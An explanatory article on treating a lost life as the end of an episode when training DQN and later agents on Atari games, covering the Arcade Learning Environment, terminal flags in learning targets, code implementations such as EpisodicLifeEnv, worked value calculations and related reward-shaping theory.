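# Treating a lost life as the end of an episode in Atari agent training

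## What is an episode in an Atari game, and what does a lost life mean to the agent?

Many Atari games give the player several lives and continue until the last one is lost. Life-loss termination is a rule for training computer programs to play these games. The learning algorithm treats the loss of any life as the end of an episode (one complete run of play), even if the game continues. Under the alternative, game-over termination, the episode ends only when the game does. The best-known agent trained with life-loss termination is the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) tested on 49 Atari games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*.

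The choice between the two rules affects how an agent learns to respond to danger. An agent shows death aversion if it has learned to avoid losing lives, for whatever reason. This habit could come from the information the agent receives and how it uses that information to estimate future rewards.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

Researchers train and compare Atari agents in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced it as a test bed for agents of general ability. The ALE runs the original games on an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, and presents each game as a reinforcement learning problem, in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent receives an observation, chooses an action, gets a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can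 over time.

In the ALE, the observation is the screen, which is 160 pixels wide and 210 high. There are 18 actions: the nine joystick positions, each with or without the button. The reward is normally the change in score since the previous observation. The console draws 60 frames a second, but agents choose a new action only every few frames. Bellemare and colleagues had their agents act every five frames. DQN acted every four and repeated its last action in between. Four is still the default in the current version of the software, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page in the ALE documentation. Acting every four frames, the agent makes 15 decisions, or steps, per second of play.

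DQN's input was the last four frames it had seen, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to greyscale, and its neural network produced one number for each available action. It did not have the rules of the game or a description of what each button does. Mnih and colleagues list the prior knowledge in their set-up as the images, the game's score, the number of actions and the life count.

### Lives

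Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), who rebuilt DQN from its published description in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, describe lives as the number of times the player can fail before the game is over. Their examples of failure are dropping the ball in Breakout and running into a shark in Seaquest.

In Breakout the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. According to the Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page, the player has five lives and scores only by destroying bricks. The player loses a life when the ball gets past the paddle. The destroyed bricks stay gone, and the player must press the fire button to serve the next ball. Until then the game gives no reward and never ends.

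In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that rescues divers and shoots sharks and enemy submarines. According to the Farama Foundation's *Seaquest* page, the game starts with one submarine in play and three in reserve, and the player earns another for every 10,000 points. The submarine explodes if it touches anything except its own divers, or if its oxygen runs out before it surfaces. Points are the only reward, and a shark or an enemy submarine is worth 20 at first, and a rescued diver 50.

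Neither game takes points away for a lost life. Roderick and colleagues note that almost all Atari games give only positive rewards. Pong, a table-tennis game, is an exception, since the player's reward is -1 whenever the opponent scores. Other exceptions include Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis, where Bellemare and colleagues found that doing nothing beat their learning agents because a player who does nothing loses no points.

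In one Pong rally that Mnih and colleagues analysed, the ball was coming towards the agent's paddle and DQN rated every action at about 0.7. A moment later, when moving down would have missed the ball, its rating for "down" fell to -0.9, close to the penalty of -1 for losing the point. In Breakout, by contrast, missing the ball gives a reward of 0, the same as any step in which no brick breaks.

The player therefore cannot detect a lost life from the score alone. Losing a life reduces the chance to score later, because the game will end sooner. In Seaquest, the screen shows the reserve submarines, so losing one also changes the picture. The ALE can report the number of lives left, and has been able to since version 0.5.0 according to the Farama Foundation's *FAQ*. This number is separate from the reward and affects learning only if the agent's designers use it.

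### Episodes, returns and values

An episode is the stretch of play over which an agent's rewards are added up. In the original ALE, an episode begins on the first frame after a reset and ends when the game ends, so all five lives of a Breakout game belong to one episode. For their benchmark, Bellemare and colleagues also stopped any episode that reached five minutes of play (18,000 frames).

The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

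R = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + γ³ r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number just below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. Mnih and colleagues set it to 0.99. The agent takes 15 steps a second, so a point 69 steps away, or 4.6 seconds, counts for half its value, and a point one minute away counts for about one ten-thousandth.

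The value of a state is the return the agent expects from it. The value of an action in a state, or its Q-value, is the return the agent expects if it takes that action and then plays as well as it can. DQN's network estimates Q-values, and the agent picks the action with the highest one, except when it deliberately moves at random. In a Breakout game shown by Mnih and colleagues, the estimated value was about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks. Before the extra points arrived, the estimate rose to about 21 when the ball was about to break through the top of the wall, and passed 23 once the ball was through and could bounce along the upper bricks by itself.

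DQN learns values by bootstrapping, which means that it updates its estimate for one state using its own estimate for the next. The value of an action must equal the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so the agent moves its estimate for the action towards that sum. It can do this after any single step, whereas an agent that learned by adding up its rewards would have to wait until the episode ended. Repeated updates pass information about distant events back from each state to the one before it.

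### The DQN target

The number towards which DQN moves its estimate is the target. For an ordinary step it is

target = r + γ max Q(next state)

where r is the reward on that step and max Q(next state) is the highest Q-value that the network gives to any action in the next state. For a step that ends the episode, the target is

target = r

and nothing more. In Mnih and colleagues' algorithm the Q-values in the target come from an older copy of the network, which stays fixed for a while so that the agent is not chasing a number that shifts with every update.

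Suppose the agent breaks a brick for a reward of 1, and the best Q-value in the next state is 17. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 17, or 17.83. A terminal flag on a stored step makes the learning algorithm count no reward after that step. If this step has the flag, the target is 1, which is 16.83 lower, even though the same thing happened on the screen.

A terminal state has a value of zero because value is a sum of future rewards, and no rewards follow the end of an episode. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the software interface through which many researchers now run the ALE, describes the usual formal device, in which the agent enters a state that it can never leave and that always gives a reward of 0. The agent does not have to learn this value, so the terminal target gives the other estimates a fixed reference. Every other target includes the network's estimate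 of the next state's value, which may be wrong and changes during training. In a game that never deducts points, zero is also the lowest value that any state can have.

It therefore matters whether a terminal flag is correct. Towers and colleagues separate termination, where the state itself ends the episode, from truncation, where the episode stops because time has run out. After a truncation the agent could have gone on collecting rewards, so the algorithm should keep the estimated value of the final state in the learning target. They give the example of a car that has to complete a set number of laps. If crossing the finish line counts as a termination, the agent has no reason to avoid a crash just beyond it. If the same finish counts as a truncation, the agent has reason to drive as though the race continued, which is safer but slower.

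The five-minute limit in the original benchmark is a time limit of this sort. Game over is a true termination, since no more points can follow. Losing a life with others in reserve is an event in the game, like game over, but points can still follow it, as they could after a time limit. Life-loss termination still flags it as terminal and so gives it a value of zero.

DQN keeps its recent steps in a replay memory and learns from small random batches of them, so it can learn from the same step more than once. In Mnih and colleagues' experiments, the memory held the last million frames. Roderick and colleagues explain that each stored step consists of the state, the action, the next state, the reward and the terminal flag. If a lost life sets the terminal flag, the flag is stored with that step and affects the learning target every time the step is sampled.

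The other part is reward clipping, which replaces each change in score with -1, 0 or +1 during training. Mnih and colleagues did this because scores differ enormously in scale from game to game, and they wanted to use the same learning rate for all of them. They acknowledged that clipping prevents the agent from telling large rewards from small ones. In Seaquest, a shark worth 20 points and a diver worth 1,000 both become +1. Clipping also limits the return. With a reward of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the return cannot exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. In a game without negative rewards, every value therefore lies between 0 and 100, and a terminal state has the lowest value, 0.

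### Training episodes and whole games

Researchers compare agents by their scores on whole games, whichever rule ended episodes in training. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) define the score as the undiscounted sum of rewards over an episode. They note that DQN's training episodes ended with each lost life, but its evaluation episodes lasted for the entire game. Mnih and colleagues had their trained agents play each game 30 times, for up to five minutes each time, and used the game's original, unclipped scores.

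Some recent papers still treat a lost life as the end of an episode during training. In the Atari experiments of *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a lost life ends the episode for the part of the agent that estimates task value, but the paper measures success by the raw score of a full game. *ANO* (2026) also ends training episodes when a life is lost and records results only when all lives are gone.

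So an agent learns to increase a slightly different quantity from the one that decides its ranking. Training discounts the rewards, usually clips them, and may cut the sum off at the first lost life. These differences are not necessarily harmful. Machado and colleagues note that agents generally score better when they learn from discounted rewards, even though the final score is not discounted. But we cannot tell from a high score alone which training rule an agent had, or why it plays as it does.

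Whole-game scoring also rewards survival, because a longer game usually offers more chances to score. *AtariBench* (2026), which tests vision-language models (models that take in both images and text) on Atari games, instead scores a fixed 30 seconds of play. Its stated reason is that when play runs until game over, a small instruction about survival in the prompt can change both behaviour and score.

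An agent might thus learn to avoid sharks without a terminal flag on lost lives, because it scored more points in games where it stayed alive. It would learn this slowly, since the missing points may lie minutes ahead, where a discount factor of 0.99 reduces them to almost nothing. Machado and colleagues accept that agents trained with game-over termination often have difficulty learning what a lost life means. With life-loss termination, the value of everything after a death is set to zero, starting with the first death in the replay memory. A trained agent avoiding a shark looks much the same on screen in either case, so its behaviour does not show whether it learned to avoid death from the score alone or from a signal its designers added.

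## How did the early DQN agents handle a lost life?

Treating a lost life as the end of an episode goes back to a single sentence in the Methods section of DeepMind's 2015 DQN paper. "Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning", the company's 2013 paper on an earlier version of the agent, does not mention lives.

### The two DQN papers

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the first DQN on seven games, including Breakout and Seaquest. They wrote that the network learned only from the video, the rewards, a terminal signal and the list of available actions, as a human player would. For a step that led to a terminal state, the learning target was the reward alone. They defined the return as a sum of rewards that runs until the game terminates, which, taken literally, means that an episode ended only when the game was over.

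The 2013 agent may not have followed that definition. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues defined the return the same way and still ended training episodes when a life was lost. They also repeated their earlier statement that clipping was the only change they made to the games' rewards during training. Their silence about lives in 2013 could therefore mean that they did not yet use the rule or did not think it worth reporting.

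When training DQN, Mnih and colleagues (2015) treated a lost life as the end of an episode. For games with a life counter, they explain, the emulator also sends the number of lives left, "which is then used to mark the end of an episode during training". They mention this at the end of the paragraph on reward clipping and give no reason for it. The rule has no effect in games without a life counter, such as Pong. In the abstract, they describe an agent that receives only the pixels and the score, but in the Methods section they include the life count in the prior knowledge. They disabled the replay memory, the separate target network and the convolutional network to measure how much DQN depended on each, but they did not test life-loss termination in this way.

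The rule of treating a lost life as the end of an episode was easy to miss. Roderick and colleagues considered it essential for matching DeepMind's scores and pointed out that the DQN paper gave little detail about it. The ALE interface they used did not provide the life count, so they had to modify the interface to apply the rule.

### The released code

DeepMind also released *DQN 3.0*, the Lua program used for the 2015 experiments. Its main loop passes each of the agent's actions to the game and returns the resulting screen, reward and terminal signal.

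During training, the loop sends the game a second value, "true", with each action. During evaluation it leaves this value out. According to a comment beside that line, episodes in test mode do not end when the agent loses a life. The code that compares life counts is in AleWrap, a separate package that connects the program to the emulator.

After a terminal signal in training, the loop requests a new episode. Under the released settings, the program plays the idle action between 1 and 30 times at the start of each episode. In games with a life counter, a training episode is a single life, so these idle actions come between lives as well as between games.

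The replay memory also treats a lost life as a boundary. The program never samples a step that starts from a terminal state, so it does not learn from the jump between the last screen of one life and the first screen of the next. It also blanks any of the network's four input frames that come from before the boundary, so the first input of a new life has one real frame and three blank ones.

In evaluation, a lost life does not end the episode, so the network has to choose actions from a mixture of frames from before and after the death, which it never had to do in training. This lasts only a few steps per life, and DeepMind did not report whether the mixed frames made any difference.

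The code includes a setting that would discard some non-terminal steps when sampling batches, which would make steps on which the agent loses a life a larger share of what the network learns from. The released scripts leave this setting off.

### One lost life, step by step

Suppose an agent in training misses the ball in Breakout and its life count drops from 5 to 4. The emulator does not report that the game is over, but the program detects the drop and sends a terminal signal anyway.

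The program stores the step with its frames, the action, a reward of 0 and a terminal flag. When the step later comes up in a batch, the code calculates

target = r + (1 − terminal) × γ max Q(next state)

The terminal flag is 1, so the second term disappears and the target is r, which is 0 here.

The estimate falls toward 0 gradually. If it was 17, the error is −17, but DQN limits every error to between −1 and 1 to keep learning stable. Bringing the estimate near 0 therefore takes many updates, from this step and similar ones. As the estimate falls, bootstrapping carries the lower value back to the steps that led up to the miss.

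The game continues, and the agent has four lives left. It learns from the next life as usual, but no reward from that life enters the target for the missed ball. When the agent loses its last life, the emulator reports game over, so the step gets a terminal flag under either rule.

### Different versions of the rule

Programmers have implemented life-loss termination in several ways. All of them give the same target for the step on which the agent loses a life, but they differ in what happens next.

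The simplest version only adds a terminal flag to the replay memory when a life is lost, and the game and the agent's view of it can continue without interruption. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018), a paper on a software framework for reinforcement learning research, describes the rule as artificial episode boundaries in the memory. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.transforms.gym_transforms* has a similar tool, which records the end of a life as a separate signal.

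Another version is a wrapper, a layer of code between the game and the agent. The best-known one is EpisodicLifeEnv, which became popular through OpenAI Baselines, a collection of reinforcement learning programs. In a copy of the Baselines file *atari wrappers*, the wrapper compares the life count with the previous one after each step and reports the end of the episode if the count has dropped but is still above zero.

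After a lost life, the training program calls the reset function, which normally starts a new game. The EpisodicLifeEnv wrapper records whether the game really ended. If it did, the wrapper starts a new game. Otherwise it plays the idle action once and returns the current screen. Restarting the game after every death would limit the agent to the parts it could reach on its first life.

A program can also apply the rule through the discount factor, because the flag has the same effect in DQN's target as a discount factor of 0 for that step. The program can store a discount factor with every step, normally 0.99, and store 0 when the agent loses a life, without having to end the episode.

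This needs more care in agents that add up several rewards before they bootstrap. A three-step target is

target = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + γ³ max Q(state after three steps)

If the agent dies on the second step, the target should be r₁ + γ r₂. A program that removed only the last term would still count r₃, a reward from the next life.

A recurrent network updates an internal memory at every step, whereas DQN has only its four frames. When a recurrent agent loses a life, the program can clear this memory or carry it over. Clearing it treats each life as a separate game, but in evaluation the memory would then have to last through all the lives. Carrying it over lets the network use information from before the death, even though its learning target still counts no reward after that point.

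Programs without recurrent networks also differ in how much of the previous life they keep. *env.py*, from a reimplementation of the later agent Rainbow, marks the episode as over when the agent loses a life, but clears the stored frames only after the whole game ends. The table compares it with the two programs described above.

| Program | What happens before the agent acts again | First input of the new life |
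|---|---|---|
| *DQN 3.0* | 1 to 30 idle actions | One new frame and three blank ones |
| *atari wrappers* | One idle action, then the fire button and one more action in games that have a fire button | Four copies of the same new frame |
| *env.py* | One idle action | One new frame and the last three of the old life |

Two papers that both report "life-loss termination" may therefore have trained their agents under slightly different conditions.

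### Practical traps

In Q\*bert, the life counter can stay at zero for a few frames before the emulator reports game over. If a wrapper ended the episode as soon as the counter reached zero, the training program would call reset before the game was over. The wrapper would then play one idle action and begin another episode that consisted only of the last few frames. EpisodicLifeEnv and *env.py* avoid this by ending the episode on a lost life only when the count is still above zero. After the last death, they wait for the emulator to report game over.

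Bonus lives can also cause errors. Suppose an agent in Seaquest has four lives, earns a fifth and then loses it. A program whose stored count is still 4 would miss the death because the current count is also 4. EpisodicLifeEnv therefore updates its stored count after every step, whether the number has gone up or down. It checks only once every four frames, so it would still miss a death if the agent gained and lost a life within the same four frames.

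Some games stop after a death until the player presses a button. The Farama Foundation lists Breakout, Bowling, Tennis and Human Cannonball as games that need the fire button after each lost life. Space War needs fire or up, and Bank Heist needs a movement. The Baselines file has a second wrapper, FireResetEnv, that presses fire whenever the training program calls reset. With EpisodicLifeEnv, the program calls reset after every death, so FireResetEnv serves each new ball in Breakout.

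If a researcher then tests the agent without EpisodicLifeEnv, FireResetEnv presses fire only at the start of the game. The agent has to serve every later ball itself, which it may never have needed to learn. It could stand still until the time limit and get a low score, even if it is good at returning the ball.

The reset function can mislead researchers too, because it does not always start a new game. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers*, a later version of the same wrappers, warns that this can confuse users when they test an agent and explains how to turn off the lost-life rule. It also fixes an error in the older wrapper, which did not check whether the idle action after a death had ended the game.

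The training program *dqn_atari_double.py*, which includes a copy of EpisodicLifeEnv, shows how evaluation can accidentally treat a lost life as the end of an episode. Its evaluation function uses the same game wrappers as its training loop, and life-loss termination is on by default. In a game with several lives, the program therefore reports the average clipped reward per life, which is not comparable with a whole-game score.

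### Death penalties and time limits

Life-loss termination does not give the agent a negative reward for dying, though a programmer could add one. *Arcade Learning Environment*, a documentation page for the reinforcement learning library Tensorforce, lists one setting that sends a terminal signal when the agent loses a life and another that adds a reward or penalty.

With a penalty p and no terminal flag, the target is

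target = r − p + γ max Q(next state)

Suppose the best Q-value after the death is 15 and the penalty is 1. The target is then 0 − 1 + 0.99 × 15 = 13.85. With life-loss termination and no penalty, the target is 0. A penalty subtracts an amount fixed in advance, whereas the terminal flag removes all the value that would have followed the death. If the program clips rewards after adding the penalty, the total reward on that step cannot fall below −1, however large the penalty.

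A time limit is a truncation, so the program should keep the estimated value of the final state. When *dqn_atari_double.py* stops a game after 24,000 steps, or about 27 minutes of play, it discards that value by storing the last step with the same flag as a death. The agent learns that the final state had no future value, even if it was playing well. Stable-Baselines3's wrapper reports termination and truncation as separate signals.

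### How the rule spread

By 2018, several of the best-known successors to DQN had adopted life-loss termination. Castro and colleagues compared the published settings of DQN and three later agents, C51, Rainbow and IQN, with the default settings of their own framework. C51 and IQN estimate how likely each possible return is after an action, while DQN estimates only the average return. Rainbow combines this approach with several other improvements to DQN.

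| Setting | DQN | C51 | Rainbow | IQN | Dopamine default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a training episode | Life loss | Life loss | Life loss | Life loss | Game over |
| Random actions late in training | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Frames before learning starts | 200,000 | 200,000 | 80,000 | 200,000 | 80,000 |
| Frames between target network updates | 40,000 | 40,000 | 32,000 | 40,000 | 32,000 |

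The later agents changed some of DQN's other settings, but all of them kept life-loss termination. This made their scores easier to compare with DQN's, but researchers could not tell from comparing the four agents how much the rule affected any agent's score. Castro and colleagues noted that other recent work used game-over termination, so researchers could not assume that two published scores came from agents trained under the same rule.

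The rule also spread through shared code. *dqn_atari_double.py* begins with a link to the wrappers in TorchBeast, a Facebook research project. OpenRL's *atari wrappers* has a copy of EpisodicLifeEnv, and garage, another reinforcement learning library, has a wrapper that does the same thing. Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing* offers the rule as an option.

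The description in the Baselines wrapper attributes the rule to DeepMind and adds a reason, "since it helps value estimation". Mnih and colleagues did not give this reason in their paper, and the description cites no experiment. PyTorch's version repeats the attribution and the reason. The Baselines function that sets up a DeepMind-style game applies the rule by default, so researchers could train agents with it without having chosen it.

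## How does the rule change what dying costs the agent?

Ending the episode when a life is lost leaves everything after the death out of the learning target. The value the agent loses by dying is the value of staying alive minus the value it assigns to what follows a lost life, so the rule increases this loss.

### The flag as a penalty

Suppose the agent loses a life and has others left. Under game-over termination the target is r + γ max Q(next state), and under life-loss termination it is r. A designer who kept game-over termination could get the same target by charging a penalty p on that step:

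r − p + γ max Q(next state) = r

p = γ max Q(next state)

The next state is the first one after the death, so max Q(next state) is the return the agent expects from its next life. The terminal flag therefore has the same effect as a penalty equal to the discounted value of the next life.

The match holds for full training as well as for a single update. Suppose a programmer trains one agent with life-loss termination until its Q-values stop changing, then uses them to calculate the penalty p for every possible death. A second agent learns with game-over termination and those penalties added to its rewards. The first agent's Q-values satisfy the second agent's learning equation at every step, and with a discount factor below 1 that equation has only one solution. If both agents learn perfectly, they end up with the same Q-values and play the same way.

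The size of this penalty depends on how many points the agent predicts it will score in its next life, not on a number set by a designer. It is close to zero for an untrained agent, which predicts almost none, and it grows as the agent gets better at scoring. It also varies by situation and is larger when the agent predicts a high score for the next life. There is no penalty on the last life, because both rules end the episode there.

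Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) write in *Observe and Look Further*, a paper on an Atari agent that learns partly from human play, that ending episodes on a lost life makes the agent risk averse, because an action that ends the episode has a value of 0. This differs from risk aversion in economics, which means disliking uncertainty itself. The agent still maximises its average return, and it takes fewer chances only because dying now reduces that return more.

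### A worked example

In a simple example game, a living agent earns an average of 0.05 points per decision, or one point every 20 decisions. After losing any life but its last, it earns nothing for 30 decisions (two seconds of play), including the one on which it dies, and then scores at the same rate as before. The example assumes for now that the agent can stay alive indefinitely.

With a discount factor of 0.99, staying alive is worth

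0.05 + 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.99² + … = 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5

After a death, the same rewards start 30 decisions later, so their discounted value is 0.99³⁰ × 5 = 3.70. Under game-over termination, the death reduces the value by 5 − 3.70 = 1.30, the discounted sum of the rewards the agent misses during the gap. Under life-loss termination, the value after the death is 0, so the death reduces it by 5. The difference between the two reductions, 3.70, is the penalty p.

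Suppose the agent can score two extra points, perhaps by shooting two sharks, but only by letting the submarine be hit. Under game-over termination, taking the hit is worth 2 + 3.70 = 5.70, more than the 5 from staying alive, so the best policy gives up the life. Under life-loss termination, taking the hit is worth only 2, so the best policy keeps the life.

The rule also changes decisions about smaller risks. For example, a move might earn an extra 0.3 points on average but have a one in ten chance of losing a life. The expected loss from that risk is 0.13 under game-over termination and 0.5 under life-loss termination, so the move is worth making only under game-over termination.

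The table shows how the two costs change with the agent's scoring rate and with the discount factor.

| Reward per decision | Discount factor | Cost of a death, game-over termination | Cost of a death, life-loss termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.30 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 13.01 | 50.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.997 | 1.44 | 16.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.999 | 1.48 | 50.00 |

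A better player loses more by dying under either rule, because each decision it misses would have earned more. Giving up a life for two points is worthwhile under both rules for a beginner who earns 0.005 per decision, but under neither for an expert who earns 0.5. For some players in between, it is worthwhile under only one rule.

Raising the discount factor increases the agent's loss from a death much more under life-loss termination than under game-over termination. Under game-over termination, the agent misses only 30 decisions' worth of reward, so it can never lose more than 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 points, whatever the discount factor. Under life-loss termination, it loses all its future reward, and the loss grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. This matters for later agents that look further ahead than DQN. Pohlen and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, which they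 describe as extending the planning horizon from 100 steps to 1,000. They trained their agent with game-over termination. With life-loss termination, the same change would have made the loss from a death in this example ten times as large.

Roderick and colleagues write that the flag essentially tells the agent to avoid losing a life "at all costs", and that it is difficult to imagine a situation in which the best policy would be to lose one. The example contains such a situation. It also shows that the penalty for dying is finite even under life-loss termination, since the agent would still give up a life for six points.

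### How far ahead the agent can see game over

In a real game every life ends sooner or later. Suppose that each life lasts 400 decisions, or about 27 seconds. The value at the start of the last life is then

5 × (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰) = 4.91

If the agent has a spare life, that life starts earning reward 430 decisions from now and adds 0.99⁴³⁰ × 4.91 = 0.065 to the value of the agent's position. That value is therefore about 4.98 with a spare life and 4.91 without one. The gap is a little over 1%, and a neural network's errors can easily be larger than that.

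A spare life is worth more to the agent as death gets closer. It is worth 0.18 when death is 300 decisions away, 1.33 when it is 100 decisions away, and 3.63 at the moment of death. An agent trained with game-over termination therefore has a strong reason to protect its last life only in the few seconds before it would lose it, and almost no reason at the start of a life to prepare for the end of the game.

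At a higher discount factor of 0.997, the last life is worth 11.66 at its start, and a spare life adds 3.20 to that. An agent trained with this discount could learn the value of its reserve lives from the score alone. At 0.99 it mostly cannot, and life-loss termination substitutes for this by treating every death like the last one.

### Why this is not a harmless bonus

Designers often add rewards of their own to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds the following reward to each step:

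F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

Potential-based shaping rewards do not change which policy is best, whatever potentials the designer chooses. Shaping rewards of any other form can change the best policy in some environments, and Ng and colleagues use this to explain several well-known failures of reward shaping.

Potential-based shaping is safe because the agent pays back whatever it gains. If a step takes it to a state with a high potential, it receives a bonus, and it loses that bonus when it leaves. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping rewards over an episode that starts in state s₀ and ends N steps later in state s_N. All the potentials in the middle cancel, which leaves

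shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot change Φ(s₀), because s₀ comes before its first action. But it can change where the episode ends, so the term with Φ(s_N) can affect its choices. In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between two terminal states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shaped reward is 109.9 for the first and 990 for the second, so the agent picks the state that gives no reward. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential of the state in which an episode ends to zero.

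Life-loss termination leaves a similar extra term. The return for one life equals the return for the rest of the game minus γᴺ times the value of the next life. In the formula above, this is equivalent to giving the state after the death a potential of minus the next life's value, then ending the episode before the agent can recover that loss.

In the worked example, a designer could use potentials to penalize a death by 3.70 by giving the first state after the death a potential of −3.74 (−3.70 after one step of discounting) and every other state a potential of 0. The agent loses 3.70 when it dies. On the next decision it leaves that state and gains 3.74, which is worth 3.70 at the time of the death. The two cancel, so the loss from dying is still 1.30. With the terminal flag, the agent receives the penalty but not the later gain.

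No other choice of potentials can reproduce the flag either. While the agent stays alive in the example, each decision leads back to the same state with no extra reward, so γΦ − Φ must be 0 and the potential of that state must be 0. The flag also adds no reward during the 30 decisions after a death, which lead back to the same state, so the potentials of the states along the way must be 0 too. The extra reward for dying would then have to be 0, but under the flag it is −3.70. The flag is therefore not potential-based shaping, and the best policy under life-loss termination may not be the best policy for the game.

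White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the effect of a cut-off of this kind in a small problem. A taxi on a five-by-five grid has to collect a passenger and take them to a destination. Each step gives a reward of −1, and turning adds a small penalty that doubles when the passenger is on board. When White set the discount factor to 0 at the pickup, the taxi reached the passenger with as few turns as possible and ignored which way it would be facing afterwards. It then had to turn more with the passenger on board, and its total reward was −8. With a discount factor of 0.1 at the pickup, the taxi approached from a better direction and the total was −7.7.

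White calls the second version soft termination. In the worked example, with a discount factor of 0.1 on the step of the death, the next life would add 0.37 to the target, and the agent would lose 4.63 by dying. The agent would still refuse to die for two points. But it could tell a death followed by a good next life from one followed by a bad one, which it cannot do when both have a value of 0.

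### What happens when rewards are negative

The flag sets the value of the future to 0, which is a penalty only if the agent expects to gain points by staying alive. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024), a paper on training Atari agents on a desktop computer, describes the flag as a negative signal for losing a life, but this is true only under that condition.

If we subtract 0.1 from every reward in the worked example, a living agent loses 0.05 points per decision, and an agent in the gap after a death loses 0.1. Staying alive is then worth −5. Under game-over termination, what follows a death is worth −6.30, so dying still leaves the agent 1.30 worse off, as it did before the subtraction. Under life-loss termination, what follows a death is worth 0, so dying now leaves the agent 5 better off, whereas before the subtraction it left the agent 5 worse off.

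If the agent loses 0.05 per decision while alive but nothing during the gap, dying is better for it than staying alive under both rules, because the losses stop during the gap. The gain is 1.30 under game-over termination and 5 under life-loss termination. Game over has this weakness under both rules because its value is always 0, and the life-loss rule extends the weakness to every death.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version of this result. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment, and a relative of AIXI that knows its environment from the start. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards and takes no more actions. Their first theorem is that a reward-maximising agent, even one with no concept of death, behaves exactly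 as if death were a state it can never leave, where every reward is 0.

The next two theorems concern an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a value above 0, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Moving the rewards from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0 is therefore enough to reverse its behaviour, because the value of death stays at 0 while all other values change. In an environment that never stops, adding the same number to every reward would change all values equally and leave the agent's choices the same. Martin and colleagues conclude that the reward range determines how strongly the agent tries to preserve itself.

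These theorems describe ideal agents that nobody could build, but the part that matters here is simple arithmetic and applies to DQN as well.

The same effect has appeared in experiments outside Atari. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given action came from the expert, and the program converts D into a reward. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) examined two common formulas for this in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. The formula −log(1 − D) always gives a positive reward, and log(D) always gives a negative one. Programs using either formula implicitly gave the end of an episode a value of 0.

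Positive rewards encourage the agent to prolong the episode. In a small example with two ordinary states and a goal, the expert walks straight to the goal. Kostrikov and colleagues calculated that the ideal discriminator gives a reward of about 0.3 for the first step and 0.477 for the second, so this route returns 0.77. Turning back once and then repeating the route returns 1.06, even though the step back gives no reward, so the agent learns to delay reaching the goal. Negative rewards encourage the agent to end the episode early, whatever the expert did.

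The most revealing test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls over. An untrained discriminator gave 0.5 for every action, so the robot received the same positive reward at every step, with no demonstrations and no information about moving forwards. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and beat an agent that had copied the expert's actions directly. It learned only from the fact that falling over stopped the rewards. Life-loss termination gives an Atari agent the same kind of signal, with each lost life in place of a fall.

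The positive reward failed completely when the task was to finish quickly. A simulated robot arm did not learn from 600 human demonstrations to reach or push a block in as few steps as possible. Kostrikov and colleagues solved both problems by having the program learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, so that an ending could be good or bad depending on what the expert had done. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) gives the same explanation for the two biases, but notes that the method struggles when an episode can end in several ways and only some are successes.

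Atari games seldom penalize survival, so the risk that the rule makes dying attractive is mostly theoretical. Pitfall!, a jungle game with three lives, does take points away, and Pohlen and colleagues list an average score of −348.8 for random play. An agent that expected to keep losing points would have a reason to die if losing a life ended the episode. But it could also stand still and lose nothing, so the best policy never has a negative value, and only an agent with poor value estimates would prefer to die.

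### Why the flag can speed up learning

Even if the rule distorts how much an agent loses by dying, it can still help the agent learn. The flag excludes the network's own estimates from the target for a fatal step, so that target is correct for the per-life task from the first time the agent dies. Under game-over termination, the network must first learn that the 30 decisions after a non-final death earn no points, and bootstrapping passes that information back one step at a time.

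The flag also shortens the chain of estimates. Suppose a game has five lives of 400 decisions each, with four gaps of 30 decisions between them. If the episode ends only at game over, the only step whose target doesn't depend on a later estimate is up to 2,120 decisions away. If the episode ends at each lost life, such a step is never more than 400 decisions away, and the replay memory holds five of them per game instead of one.

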